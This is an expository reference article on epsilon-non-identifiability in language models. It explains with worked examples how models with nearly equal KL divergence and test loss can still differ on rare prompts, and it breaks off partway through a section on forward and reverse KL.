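# Epsilon-non-identifiability: models that are nearly equal in KL divergence but differ on rare inputs

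## Background: sequence models, KL divergence and identifiability

Two probability models of text are epsilon-non-identifiable when a test of their predictions hardly separates them, yet they complete some rare prompt differently. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. It argues that some useful abilities of large language models do not follow from good prediction alone and need a separate explanation.

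One of their examples uses an artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by equally many b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Suppose two models both have the best possible test loss, a score for how well a model predicts text from outside its training data. On the prompt aab, both models add one b and stop. On abaa, which begins no sentence of the language, one model may add bb so that the a's and b's at least match in number, while the other stops at once. The test loss does not favour either model, because it averages only over sentences of the language.

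### From next tokens to whole sequences

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. An autoregressive model takes a prefix, meaning the tokens so far, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence yields a probability for the whole of it:

q(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

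The bar means "given". With only two tokens, a and b, and sequences of length two, such a model consists of three small distributions: one for the first token, one for the token after a, and one for the token after b. Let the first token be a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. After a, let the next token be a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8, and after b let the two be equally likely. The four possible sequences then have these probabilities:

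| Sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| ab | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| ba | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| bb | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |

The sequence probabilities sum to one, so the three next-token distributions determine a distribution over whole sequences. We can also recover the next-token probabilities from the sequence probabilities. Sequences that start with b have total probability 0.10, and ba has probability 0.05, so the probability of a after b is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. This division is possible only because b has nonzero probability as the first token.

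### KL divergence and test loss

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over all sequences x. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of p's probability to q's, taken over sequences drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

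Suppose p is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, and q is the distribution of a fair coin. Then KL(p||q) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 come from p alone. So when p is the data distribution and q is a model, the log ratio for each sequence is weighted by how often that sequence occurs in the data.

Test loss is the average of −log q(x) over unseen data, and one line of algebra connects it with KL:

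−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, that is, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model. The second is KL(p||q). For the coin, the entropy is 0.500 nats and the fair-coin model has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693, which is 0.500 plus the 0.193 just computed. No choice of model alters the entropy, so minimising the loss and minimising the KL from the data are the same task. (A real test set is finite and gives only an estimate of the average.)

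The same split holds for each token. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss as an irreducible part plus the KL between the true and predicted next-token distributions, averaged over contexts. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, consider each prefix length n separately and show that the loss on the next token cannot be lower than the entropy of that token given the n tokens before it.

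Researchers usually report loss per token or per byte, but the KL divergence between distributions over sequences adds up over the whole length, so a small figure per token can be a large one per document. Also, two models with equal losses are the same distance from the data but need not be close to each other. For example, if the data come from a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.4 and a model that gives it 0.6 are both 0.020 nats from the data, so they have the same loss even though they disagree about which side is more likely.

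### Support, and prefixes that never occur

The support of a distribution is the set of sequences to which it gives more than zero probability. Suppose we change the two-token example so that the data never start with b, aa has probability 0.2, and ab has probability 0.8. The support is then just aa and ab. Two models match the data on the first token and on the token after a, but after b, the first model gives a probability of 0.99 to a, and the second gives it 0.01. This difference doesn't affect the KL because ba and bb have zero weight in the sum. Both models have a KL of exactly zero and a loss equal to the entropy of the data.

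The result also holds when both models give b some probability as a first token. Ordinary neural networks do this because their output layer gives every token at least a little probability. For example, if both models start with b one time in a thousand, each gives a thousandth of its probability to sequences that never occur. Each then has a KL of −ln 0.999, about 0.001 nats, whatever it does after b.

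If a prefix has zero probability under the data, so does every sequence that begins with it, and the model's next-token distributions after that prefix have zero weight in the KL. The prompt abaa is such a prefix. As Reizinger and colleagues point out, the data distribution does not define a correct completion for it (the division from the two-token example becomes zero over zero), while a trained model always has some distribution over completions. More data cannot help, because none of it will contain the prefix. A difference on a rare input, meaning a prefix with small but positive probability, does raise the KL, but by the chain rule for KL only in proportion to how often the prefix occurs.

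### The classical notion of identifiability

Statisticians were studying identifiability, the question of whether unlimited data could determine a model, long before language models existed. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) gave the problem its general form. It defines a "structure" as a full account of how the observations arise, including the distribution of any hidden variables and the equations that link them to the observable ones. Each structure generates exactly one distribution of observations. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution, and a structure is identifiable within a set of candidates if no other candidate is equivalent to it. A model with parameters is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data.

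The bias of a coin is identifiable. Coins with heads probabilities 0.8 and 0.7 produce different distributions of tosses, so we can tell them apart from a long enough run of tosses.

Koopmans and Reiersol illustrate a failure of identifiability with a straight line whose variables are measured with error. The true quantities satisfy y = α + βx, but an observer who wants to find the slope β sees only X = x + u and Y = y + v. The errors u and v are independent of x, jointly normal and possibly correlated with each other. If x is also normal, then X and Y are jointly normal, and the observer can learn only their two means, two variances and covariance. Many slopes are consistent with the same five numbers. The table lists three sets of parameter values that generate exactly the same distribution, in which X and Y each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1 (the numbers are illustrative).

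| Slope β | Variance of x | Variances of the errors u and v | Covariance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 1.75 and 1.75 | 1.25 |

In the first account, the line produces all of the correlation between X and Y. In the second, the errors produce all of it. In the third, the errors contribute more than the total correlation, because the line's contribution has the opposite sign. Koopmans and Reiersol show that any slope is compatible with the distribution of X and Y if the variance of x is small enough.

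The slope becomes identifiable when x is not normal. Normal errors add nothing to measures of shape beyond variance and covariance, such as skewness, so any skewness in the observations must come from x, and comparing how it appears in X and Y gives β. Any departure from normality is enough, so the slope can be identifiable in the strict sense even when the departure is too small to detect in any sample of realistic size.

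Koopmans and Reiersol knew that their notion of identifiability is an idealisation. It concerns what one could infer from exact knowledge of the distribution, which they call "a limit not attainable but approachable". Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971) shows that, under mild conditions, a parameter vector is identifiable among its near neighbours exactly when its information matrix is nonsingular. That matrix describes how fast KL grows as one moves away from the parameters, so if it is singular, there is a direction in which KL does not grow, to a first approximation.

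In a language model, the structure is the set of next-token distributions, and the observations are the distribution over sequences. If some prefixes never occur in the data, the structure is not identifiable, as the example of two models that differ only after b shows. If every sequence has positive probability, the structure is identifiable, because dividing one sequence probability by another gives each next-token distribution, even after the rarest prefixes. But this holds only for a model that equals the data distribution exactly. In practice, training stops at some small distance from the data distribution, and this distance is the epsilon in epsilon-non-identifiability.

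### The saturation regime

Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly in many different ways, and much recent theory of deep learning asks why the fit that training finds also does well on new data. Theorists call this setting the interpolation regime. In the saturation regime, the test loss is also at or near its minimum, several solutions share that minimum, and the open question is which of them training has found. Inductive bias is whatever makes training prefer one solution to another of equal loss, whether the architecture, the optimiser or the initialisation.

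Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) coined the term in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text generated by a random grammar, a hidden Markov model or an existing language model. Because they knew the process behind the text, they could compute the true probabilities and hence the lowest possible loss, which let them check for saturation. Models near that minimum still differed when the researchers adapted them to new tasks. Accuracy on those tasks kept rising with further training after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss. The models' predictions were nearly the same, and the differences lay in their internal representations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models with equal loss can still differ, but it does not concern rare prompts.

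Reizinger and colleagues adopted the term "saturation" for a wider set of questions, including how models complete odd prompts. They also noticed that theoretical work often assumes a KL divergence of exactly zero, while experimenters use the term when the loss is only close to its best value. A property that holds in the exact case can fail in the approximate one.

Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so it is hard to establish how close today's models come to it. In 2022 Liu and colleagues judged saturation on real large-scale data to be computationally infeasible. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolated from the losses of public models and estimated the floor on loss at 0.593 bits per byte for text in 512-byte windows. The best loss they measured under the same settings was 0.638, for the open model Kimi-K2-Base. They call the uncertainty of the floor their most important limitation.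 If the estimate is right, the gap of 0.044 bits per byte adds up to about 23 bits of KL over a 512-byte passage, so a model can be near saturation per byte and still be far from the data distribution over whole passages.

The question of which solution training found arises well before saturation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, trained two models of three billion parameters on the same data, one with a standard optimiser and one with a variant that encourages agreement between the gradients of different batches. Their validation losses were 1.606 and 1.602. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first scored 44% and the second 59%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the second scored lower, 29.6% against 32.8%. The second model's slightly better prediction may account for part of the gain. Results with another optimiser, Muon, provide a useful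 comparison. Muon lowered the loss by 0.029, about seven times as much, but raised average accuracy across the benchmarks by less, 2.3 points against 3.2.

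## The definition, and how it differs from classical identifiability

Reizinger and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoregressive model can fail to be identifiable: functional non-identifiability, ε-non-identifiability (ε, or epsilon, is a small positive number) and parameter non-identifiability. A model with two tokens, a and b, and sequences of length two is enough to illustrate all three.

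Functional non-identifiability means that the distribution over sequences does not determine all the next-token distributions. It arises when some prefix has zero probability, for example, the prefix b when no sequence in the data starts with b.

Now suppose that one sequence in a thousand starts with b, and that under the data distribution p the token after b is a with probability 0.9. Every prefix has positive probability, so p determines all of its next-token distributions, and functional non-identifiability cannot occur. But take a model q that equals p except after b, where it lowers the probability of a to 0.4. The KL between the two next-token distributions after b is 0.551 nats. Only a thousandth of sequences start with b, so KL(p||q) is about 0.00055 nats. The property "after b, a is the more likely token" holds for p and fails for q, so it is ε-non-identifiable for any ε at least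 as large as KL(p||q).

Parameter non-identifiability means that different parameter values produce the same distribution. Suppose a model computes the log-odds that the first token is *a* by multiplying two weights, u and v. Weights of 1 and 2 give log-odds of 2, which is a probability of about 0.88, and so do weights of 0.5 and 4. The two settings make identical predictions but respond differently to further training. A small step of gradient descent changes the product uv at a rate proportional to u² + v², which is 5 for the weights 1 and 2 and 16.25 for the weights 0.5 and 4. On new data, the predictions of the second model therefore start to change more than three times as fast. Real networks always have some freedom of this sort. For example, neurons can trade places without changing what the network computes, as Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical and structural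 identifiability in representation learning*. This freedom may be one source of the differences that appear when researchers fine-tune models of equal loss.

*Lessons from Identifiability for Understanding Large Language Models*, a workshop abstract by Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, uses "approximate non-identifiability" as a synonym for ε-non-identifiability. This name is arguably clearer, because the open question is whether a model that is only close to p shares p's properties.

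### Two versions of the definition

In the body of their paper, Reizinger and colleagues informally define a property of a distribution p as ε-non-identifiable if there is a distribution q with KL(p||q) ≤ ε that lacks the property. In most applications p is the distribution of the data and q is a model, so KL(p||q) is how much the model's test loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Distributions whose KL divergence is at most ε are near-equivalent.

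The definition compares a model with the data, but it also covers two trained models that disagree. If both are within ε of p and only one has some property, then one of them must differ from p on that property. So either the property or its negation is ε-non-identifiable for p.

An appendix to the paper states the definition formally, in three steps. A property A is a function that assigns 1 or 0 to every distribution over the set of sequences: 1 if the distribution has the property, and 0 if not. The function divides the distributions into two classes, those with the property and those without. Finally, A is ε-non-identifiable if there are a p with the property and a q without it such that KL(p||q) ≤ ε. Side by side, the two versions are:

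- Informal, for a given p with A(p) = 1: some q has A(q) = 0 and KL(p||q) ≤ ε.
- Formal: some p and some q have A(p) = 1, A(q) = 0 and KL(p||q) ≤ ε.

The only difference is that the informal version fixes p in advance, for instance as the distribution of the training text, while the formal version allows any distribution that has the property, including one that resembles no text anyone has written.

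Classical theory contains the same distinction. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) distinguish a quantity that is identifiable "at" a particular observed distribution from one that is identifiable "everywhere", meaning at every distribution that could have been observed. The informal version describes a failure at p, while the formal version describes a failure to be identifiable everywhere, which requires only one p at which identifiability fails.

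An example from *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of what "identification" means in econometrics, illustrates the difference. An economist wants the slope of a supply curve, which is the extra quantity that producers offer when the price rises by one unit. Consumers' income shifts demand but not supply, so changes in income move the market along the supply curve and reveal its slope. If an extra unit of income goes with 2 more units sold and a price that is higher by 4, the slope is 2/4 = 0.5. But if income has no effect on demand, both changes are zero and every slope fits the data. Lewbel therefore counts the slope as not identifiable unless the economist's assumptions exclude that one case. This strictness is reasonable because econometricians do not know beforehand which case is true, and in this example they can meet the standard by assuming that income affects demand.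 Once the definition tolerates a positive KL divergence, the strict standard becomes almost impossible to meet.

### What changes from the classical notion

The most obvious change is the tolerance itself. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, quote a standard definition from the literature on causal inference, by Pearl and Bareinboim. A question Q about a model M is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution P of the data also give the same answer:

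P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

The corresponding requirement with a tolerance is

KL(p||q) ≤ ε ⇒ A(p) = A(q)

and a property that p has is ε-non-identifiable when some q violates this. Maclaren and Nicholson argue that the exact version leaves out something that estimation needs. It guarantees that only one answer fits the distribution, but not that the answer is stable, in the sense that a small error in the distribution leads to a small error in the answer. Some quantities are identifiable and still impossible to estimate for this reason, the mean of an unbounded quantity among them. In these terms, ε-non-identifiability is a lack of stability, with KL as the measure of what counts as a small error.

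Econometricians studied near-equality long before Reizinger and colleagues did. In *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, Bertanha and Moreira (2016) bring together results on "nearly unidentified" parameters and on hypotheses that no test can usefully tell apart, because distributions that satisfy one lie arbitrarily close to distributions that satisfy the other. They measure closeness mainly by total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event) and by a weaker distance that corresponds to convergence in distribution. Reizinger and colleagues use KL instead, which ties the tolerance directly to a language model's test loss.

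#### A property in place of a parameter

Reizinger and colleagues also say that their definition differs from traditional ones because it concerns whether a distribution has a property, such as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Earlier definitions allow something similar. Lewbel defines identification for "parameters or features" of a model and allows the feature to be the sign of an elasticity, which is close to a yes-or-no property. Basse and Bojinov let the target be any function of the parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression without the variance of its noise.

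In a typical classical case, the quantity of interest is a parameter of the process that generates the distribution, such as the slope of Koopmans and Reiersol's line, and the problem is that several values of it produce the same distribution. A property in the sense of Reizinger and colleagues is instead a function of the distribution itself. Lewbel's example of such a quantity is the median of a continuous variable, which is identifiable because anyone who knows the distribution can calculate it. For the same reason, every property that fits the formal definition is identifiable in the classical sense. If ε were zero, KL(p||q) ≤ ε would force q to equal p, and A(p) and A(q) could not differ, so a property can be ε-non-identifiable only when ε is positive.

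Epsilon-non-identifiability does not quite contain functional non-identifiability as a special case, although Reizinger and colleagues describe it as a relaxation of that notion. When abaa has probability zero, the data distribution does not define a completion for it, so the property "completes abaa with matching numbers of a's and b's" is not a function of the data distribution. It becomes one only when abaa has positive probability, however small.

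#### A unique minimum is not enough

Reizinger and colleagues interpret classical identifiability in machine learning as a guarantee that only one model minimises the test loss. The guarantee is useful because researchers can then study how that model behaves on unusual inputs or after an intervention, even if no training run reaches it. In the example where b is a rare first token, the guarantee holds because the only minimiser is p, which favours a after b. But a training run that stops 0.00055 nats above the minimum may have produced q, which favours b. The example is therefore ε-non-identifiable even though its minimiser is unique, and what researchers prove about the minimiser need not hold for models close to it.

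Nelson and colleagues, who credit Reizinger and colleagues with formalising ε-non-identifiability for KL, define "ε-near-identifiability", which applies the tolerance to a network's internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes from each input. The representations are near-identifiable if, for any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss exactly, a simple transformation such as a rotation brings one set of vectors to within ε of the other. ε-non-identifiability instead allows the losses to differ by ε, and its result is either yes or no.

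The two definitions also treat rare inputs differently. Nelson and colleagues measure the gap between representations by its largest value over all inputs, apart from a set with total probability zero, so an input that occurs once in a billion times counts as much as a common one. KL weights each input by its probability, so the same input hardly counts. Nelson and colleagues' guarantee would thus be stronger for rare inputs, but it concerns exact minimisers, which real training does not produce. They also cite a result by Nielsen and others showing that a small KL between next-token distributions does not force the representations in a model's last layer to be close.

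#### The answer depends on ε

In the classical sense a quantity is identifiable or it is not. With a tolerance, the answer depends on a number that someone has to choose, and Reizinger and colleagues ask only that it be small. A property that is ε-non-identifiable for one ε is so for every larger one, since a q within the smaller distance is also within the larger. For each p and each property there is consequently a threshold:

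ε*(p) = the greatest lower bound of KL(p||q) over all q without the property

The property is ε-non-identifiable for p when ε is above the threshold, and below it every near-equivalent model shares the property. Giving the threshold is more informative than just saying that a property is ε-non-identifiable, because the threshold can be compared with how close a model actually is to p. In the example with the rare first token b, ε-non-identifiability would be a serious problem at ε = 0.001 but would tell us little at ε = 5. (KL here is measured over whole sequences, not per token.) Reizinger and colleagues' proof about in-context learning covers every positive ε, but its prompt gets longer as ε shrinks, so the property changes with ε.

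#### No equivalence classes

Observational equivalence is symmetric and transitive, and so it sorts structures into separate classes. Near-equivalence has neither feature.

Epsilon-non-identifiability is not symmetric because KL divergence is not. Let p be a coin that always lands heads and q a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99. Then KL(p||q) = −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010 nats, while KL(q||p) is infinite, because q sometimes lands tails and p never does. A language model's expected loss therefore rises only slightly if the model gives a small probability to text that never occurs, but becomes infinite if it gives zero probability to text that does occur.

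Near-equivalence is not transitive either. Suppose three coins have heads probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and ε is 0.03. The KL from 0.5 to 0.6 is 0.020 nats and from 0.6 to 0.7 it is 0.023, so each coin is near-equivalent to the next. But the KL from 0.5 to 0.7 is 0.087, nearly three times the tolerance. A long enough chain of small steps connects any two coins that can land either way, so building classes from near-equivalence would put all such coins in one class. The equivalence classes in the formal definition are the distributions with the property and the distributions without it, and they do not depend on ε or KL.

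### Why the formal version is too weak

The chain of coins also shows that almost every property satisfies the formal version for every ε, which is a problem with that version. This observation and the derivation below are this reference's own, not the paper's.

Take a finite set of sequences, such as all sequences up to some maximum length over a finite vocabulary, and consider the distributions with full support, which give every sequence positive probability. Let A be any property that some of these distributions have and others lack. Choose a full-support p₀ with the property and a full-support p₁ without it, and mix them in gradually changing proportions:

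r_k = (1 − k/K) p₀ + (k/K) p₁,  for k = 0, 1, …, K

These mixtures lead from p₀ to p₁ in K equal steps, and all of them have full support. Since p₀ has the property and p₁ lacks it, there is a first mixture s that lacks it, and the mixture r just before s has it.

It remains to show that r and s are close. At each sequence x their probabilities differ by (p₀(x) − p₁(x))/K. A standard inequality bounds KL by squared differences of this kind:

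KL(r||s) ≤ Σ (r(x) − s(x))² / s(x) ≤ (1/K²) · Σ (p₀(x) − p₁(x))² / m

Here m is the smallest probability that either p₀ or p₁ gives to any sequence. It is positive because there are finitely many sequences and both distributions have full support, and no mixture of the two gives any sequence a probability below m. The last sum does not depend on the number of steps K, so the bound shrinks towards zero as K grows. For any ε > 0, enough steps therefore produce an r with the property and an s without it such that KL(r||s) ≤ ε, which is all the formal definition requires. In topological terms, the full-support distributions form a connected set on which KL is continuous, so no property can split them into two groups with a KL gap between them.

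Suppose we lower a coin's heads probability from 0.9 to 0.1 in equal steps, and the property is "heads is more likely than tails". With steps of 0.1, the last coin with the property has a heads probability of 0.6 and is 0.020 nats from the fair coin, which lacks it. With steps of 0.01, the last such coin has a heads probability of 0.51 and the distance is 0.0002 nats. With steps of 0.001, the distance is 0.000002 nats. The property is therefore ε-non-identifiable under the formal definition for every positive ε, even though it concerns a common event and the argument doesn't involve rare inputs. The definition applies to this property as readily as to in-context learning, so it cannot explain what is special about in-context learning.

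Some properties are exceptions. For example, every distribution with full support gives positive probability to the sequence aab, so the derivation does not apply to that property. If p has the property and q does not, then q gives aab zero probability and KL(p||q) is infinite.

Another solution is to admit fewer distributions. If a coin's heads probability can only be 0.8 or 0.3, no chain of small steps connects the two. The KL divergence from 0.8 to 0.3 is 0.534 nats, so "heads is more likely than tails" is not ε-non-identifiable for any ε below that value. When economists' hypotheses are too close to test, Bertanha and Moreira similarly advise restricting either the class of models or the hypothesis. For neural networks, Reizinger and colleagues suggest that a property may become identifiable if we count only the solutions the optimiser can reach. That is a reasonable hope, but we would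 need to know which solutions those are, and the formal definition currently covers all probability distributions.

The version about a given p is therefore the useful one. Reizinger and colleagues' main result also relies on it, since their proof about in-context learning starts with a particular p and constructs a q near it. The weakness of the formal version does not affect that proof.

A theorem in Genin and Kelly's *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017) helps explain why the two versions differ. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, for any limit on the chance of error, there is a method that keeps the chance of accepting the hypothesis within that limit when it is false, and accepts it with probability approaching one as the sample grows when it is true. They prove that, under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open ones. For a coin, a hypothesis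 is open if every heads probability that satisfies it is surrounded by a small interval of probabilities that also satisfy it. For example, "heads is more likely than tails" is open, but "the coin is exactly fair" is not, and data can refute exact fairness but never verify it.

On a finite set of sequences, a small KL from p forces every probability under q to be close to the one under p. So if p is in the interior of the set of distributions with the property, its threshold ε*(p) is positive. If p is on the boundary, distributions without the property come arbitrarily close and the threshold is zero. An open property has no boundary points among the distributions that satisfy it, so it is safe at every such p for a small enough ε. But how small ε must be depends on p, and there may be no positive value that works for every p. The formal version does not capture this dependence because it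 always allows a choice of p closer to the boundary.

At the opposite extreme, a property is unsafe at every p that has it, however small ε is. Bertanha and Moreira describe such cases, in which every distribution that satisfies one hypothesis is a limit of distributions that satisfy the other. These failures are much more serious than a close pair somewhere near a boundary.

### A property that survives a small KL

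Suppose a sequence consists of a single choice between the tokens a and b, and p gives a probability of 0.9. The property is "a is the more likely of the two". A model q that lacks it must give a some probability x of 0.5 or less, and its distance from p is

KL(p||q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/x) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − x))

This expression is zero at x = 0.9 and increases as x falls. The closest model to p that lacks the property is therefore the one with x = 0.5, at a distance of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. For any ε below 0.368, every near-equivalent model still favours a. A model within 0.3 nats of the best possible test loss, for example, must have the property, whatever its architecture or training.

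The same calculation gives the threshold for other values of p:

| Probability of a under p | Threshold ε*(p), in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.501 | 0.000002 |
| 0.51 | 0.0002 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 0.131 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 |

The formal version depends only on the lower end of this range, which falls to zero as p approaches an even split. When the definition is applied to a given p, a distribution with a clear preference still has its own threshold.

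The guarantee also holds for larger vocabularies. Any token with a probability above 0.5 is the most likely one, so a model in which a is no longer the sole most likely token must give it 0.5 or less, and is therefore still at least 0.368 nats from p. The minimum divergence is often higher. If p assigns 0.9 to a and 0.05 to each of two other tokens, the closest such model q assigns 0.475 to both a and one of the others, and is 0.463 nats from p.

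These figures hold only if every sequence contains the choice. If the choice arises only after a particular prefix, the threshold for the whole distribution is 0.368 times the probability of that prefix. The threshold is 0.00037 nats for a prefix that begins one sequence in a thousand, and less than a millionth of a nat for a prefix that begins one in a million.

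## Why a difference on a rare input costs so little KL

The threshold shrinks as the prefix becomes less probable because the chain rule for KL divergence splits the KL between two models into one contribution per prefix, each weighted by that prefix's probability.

### The chain rule

A model's probability for a sequence is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log ratio for a sequence is a sum:

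log( p(x) / q(x) ) = Σ_t log( p(x_t | x_<t) / q(x_t | x_<t) )

Here x_<t stands for the tokens before position t. KL(p||q) is the average of the left side over sequences drawn from p, and therefore also the sum of the averages of the terms on the right. To average one term, sort the sequences by the prefix s that they have at that position. A fraction p(s) of all sequences begin with s, and among these the next token is y with probability p(y|s). Their average log ratio is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after s, or the local KL for short. Adding up over all prefixes of all lengths gives

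KL(p||q) = Σ_s p(s) · KL( p(·|s) || q(·|s) )

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) states the rule in this form and credits it to Malagutti and others.

The two-token model from the background section makes a convenient check. Let q agree with p on the first token but differ from it after both a and b:

| Prefix s | p(s) | Probability of a next, under p | Under q | Local KL | Contribution |
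|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.051 |

The total is 0.074 nats, and summing over the four sequences aa, ab, ba and bb gives the same figure. The local KL after b is twenty times the local KL after a, but it contributes only about twice as much to the total because b is the rarer prefix.

Now suppose q differs from p only after certain prefixes, whose probabilities add up to π. Each contributes its probability times its local KL, so

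KL(p||q) ≤ π · (largest local KL)

Reizinger and colleagues use this argument in their proof about in-context learning, bounding the KL by a constant times the probability of the prompts they alter. The largest local KL is rarely large. If q gives every token a probability of at least m, the local KL cannot exceed ln(1/m), which is 13.8 nats when m is one in a million.

When two models differ throughout an answer, the prompt counts as one prefix, and the prompt plus each partial answer counts as another. For a 100-token answer, the probabilities of these prefixes can add up to 100 times the probability of the prompt, which is still very small if the prompt is rare enough.

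### Comparison with a measured test loss

Suppose a prompt begins one sequence in a billion, and p then assigns probability 0.9 to token a and 0.1 to token b. If q assigns 0.5 to each, the local KL is 0.368 nats and KL(p||q) is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. If q reverses the two probabilities, the local KL is 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats and KL(p||q) is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ nats. Even if q reversed such probabilities at each of 100 tokens, the total would be only 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

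The error in a typical test loss is many orders of magnitude larger than this. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained a small language model with 16 combinations of design choices, using two random seeds for each. The best combination had a test loss of 3.6792 nats per token with one seed and 3.6750 with the other. Across the experiment, the standard deviation between runs that differed only in their seed was about 0.0036 nats per token. Sengupta's sequences are 1,024 tokens long, so reversing the two probabilities after the rare prompt would add 1.7 × 10⁻¹² nats per token, about two billion times less than that standard deviation.

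A larger test set removes only part of this error. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) measured loss on 204,800 sequences of about 4,096 tokens each (838 million tokens in all). For a model of 50 million parameters, they estimated the error from the finite test set at 0.00063 nats per token and the standard deviation between seeds, which more test data would not reduce, at 0.00267.

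These errors somewhat overstate the difficulty of comparing two particular models. If both are scored on the same text, much of the sampling error cancels, and it cancels completely if q equals p everywhere except after the rare prompt. But then the losses can differ only if the prompt occurs in the test set. In a set the size of Ajroldi and colleagues', a prompt with a probability of one in a billion would occur with a probability of about 0.0002. If it did not occur, the two measured losses would be equal. If it occurred once, reversing the two probabilities would change the log-probability of one token by 2.2 nats, and the average over 838 million tokens by less than 3 × 10⁻⁹ nats.

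Estimating the KL directly does not avoid the problem. Researchers can't compute the KL between two neural language models exactly, because the sum has a term for every possible text, so they estimate it from samples. The simplest method averages log(p/q) over texts drawn from p, but the estimate is so noisy that it is sometimes negative, which a true KL never is. Amini and colleagues use the chain rule to reduce the noise. They sample a text and then compute the local KL exactly at each of its prefixes. They tested this on a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Both methods estimated the KL between the fine-tuned and original models at 6.76 nats, but with one sample per prompt the standard deviation was 0.11 for the new method and 0.16 for the simple one.

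Both methods evaluate the models only at prefixes that appear in the samples. If two models differ only after a prompt with a probability of one in a billion, a million samples would give an estimate of exactly zero about 999 times in 1,000.

### What a small KL guarantees

The chain rule also works in the other direction. All of its terms are zero or positive, so no term can exceed the total. If KL(p||q) ≤ ε, then after a prefix of probability π,

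local KL ≤ ε/π

By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL of K nats differ by at most √(K/2) in the probability they give to any event. For the distributions 0.9/0.1 and 0.5/0.5, K is 0.368 and the bound is 0.43, slightly above the true difference of 0.4. After a prefix of probability π, the KL between the next-token distributions of p and q is at most ε/π, so their next-token probabilities can differ by at most √(ε/(2π)).

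With ε = 10⁻⁴, the guarantee looks like this:

| Probability of the prefix, π | Local KL is at most | Next-token probabilities differ by at most | A token with probability 0.9 under p has, under q, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.829 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.224 | 0.676 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.193 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | no limit | 0 |

For π = 0.01 the guarantee is strong, since q must favour the same token as p and by nearly the same margin. For π = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives √50 ≈ 7.1, which is no restriction, because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. A tighter inequality than Pinsker's would not rule out a large difference here, because a model that swaps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after such a prefix is only 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ nats from p. It could do the same after more than fifty such prefixes and stay within an ε of 10⁻⁴.

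For the yes-or-no property "a is the more likely token", the threshold derived earlier, 0.368 times the prefix's probability π, gives a slightly better cut-off than Pinsker's inequality. When a has probability 0.9 and π is above ε/0.368 (0.00027 in this example), a is also the more likely token in every near-equivalent model.

The tolerance ε limits the total KL over all prefixes, so a flaw that follows a pattern can exceed it even if each affected input is rare. Suppose a model goes wrong after ten thousand different prompts, each with a probability of one in a million. Together the prompts have a probability of 0.01, so a local KL of 0.368 after each of them would add 0.0037 nats, 37 times the tolerance. The KL a difference adds depends on the total probability of all the inputs it affects, not on how rare each one is. A systematic weakness with questions in a minority language, for example,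 could add a lot of KL even if no single question recurs.

### Forward and reverse KL

Statisticians often call KL(p||q) the forward KL and KL(q||p) the reverse KL, where p is the data distribution and q is the model's. The reverse KL averages over text that the model produces. The example of the coin that always lands heads showed how much the two can differ.

If q behaves like p except that with probability λ it produces nonsense of a kind that p never produces, it multiplies the probability of every sequence from p by 1 − λ, so

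KL(p||q) = −ln(1 − λ)

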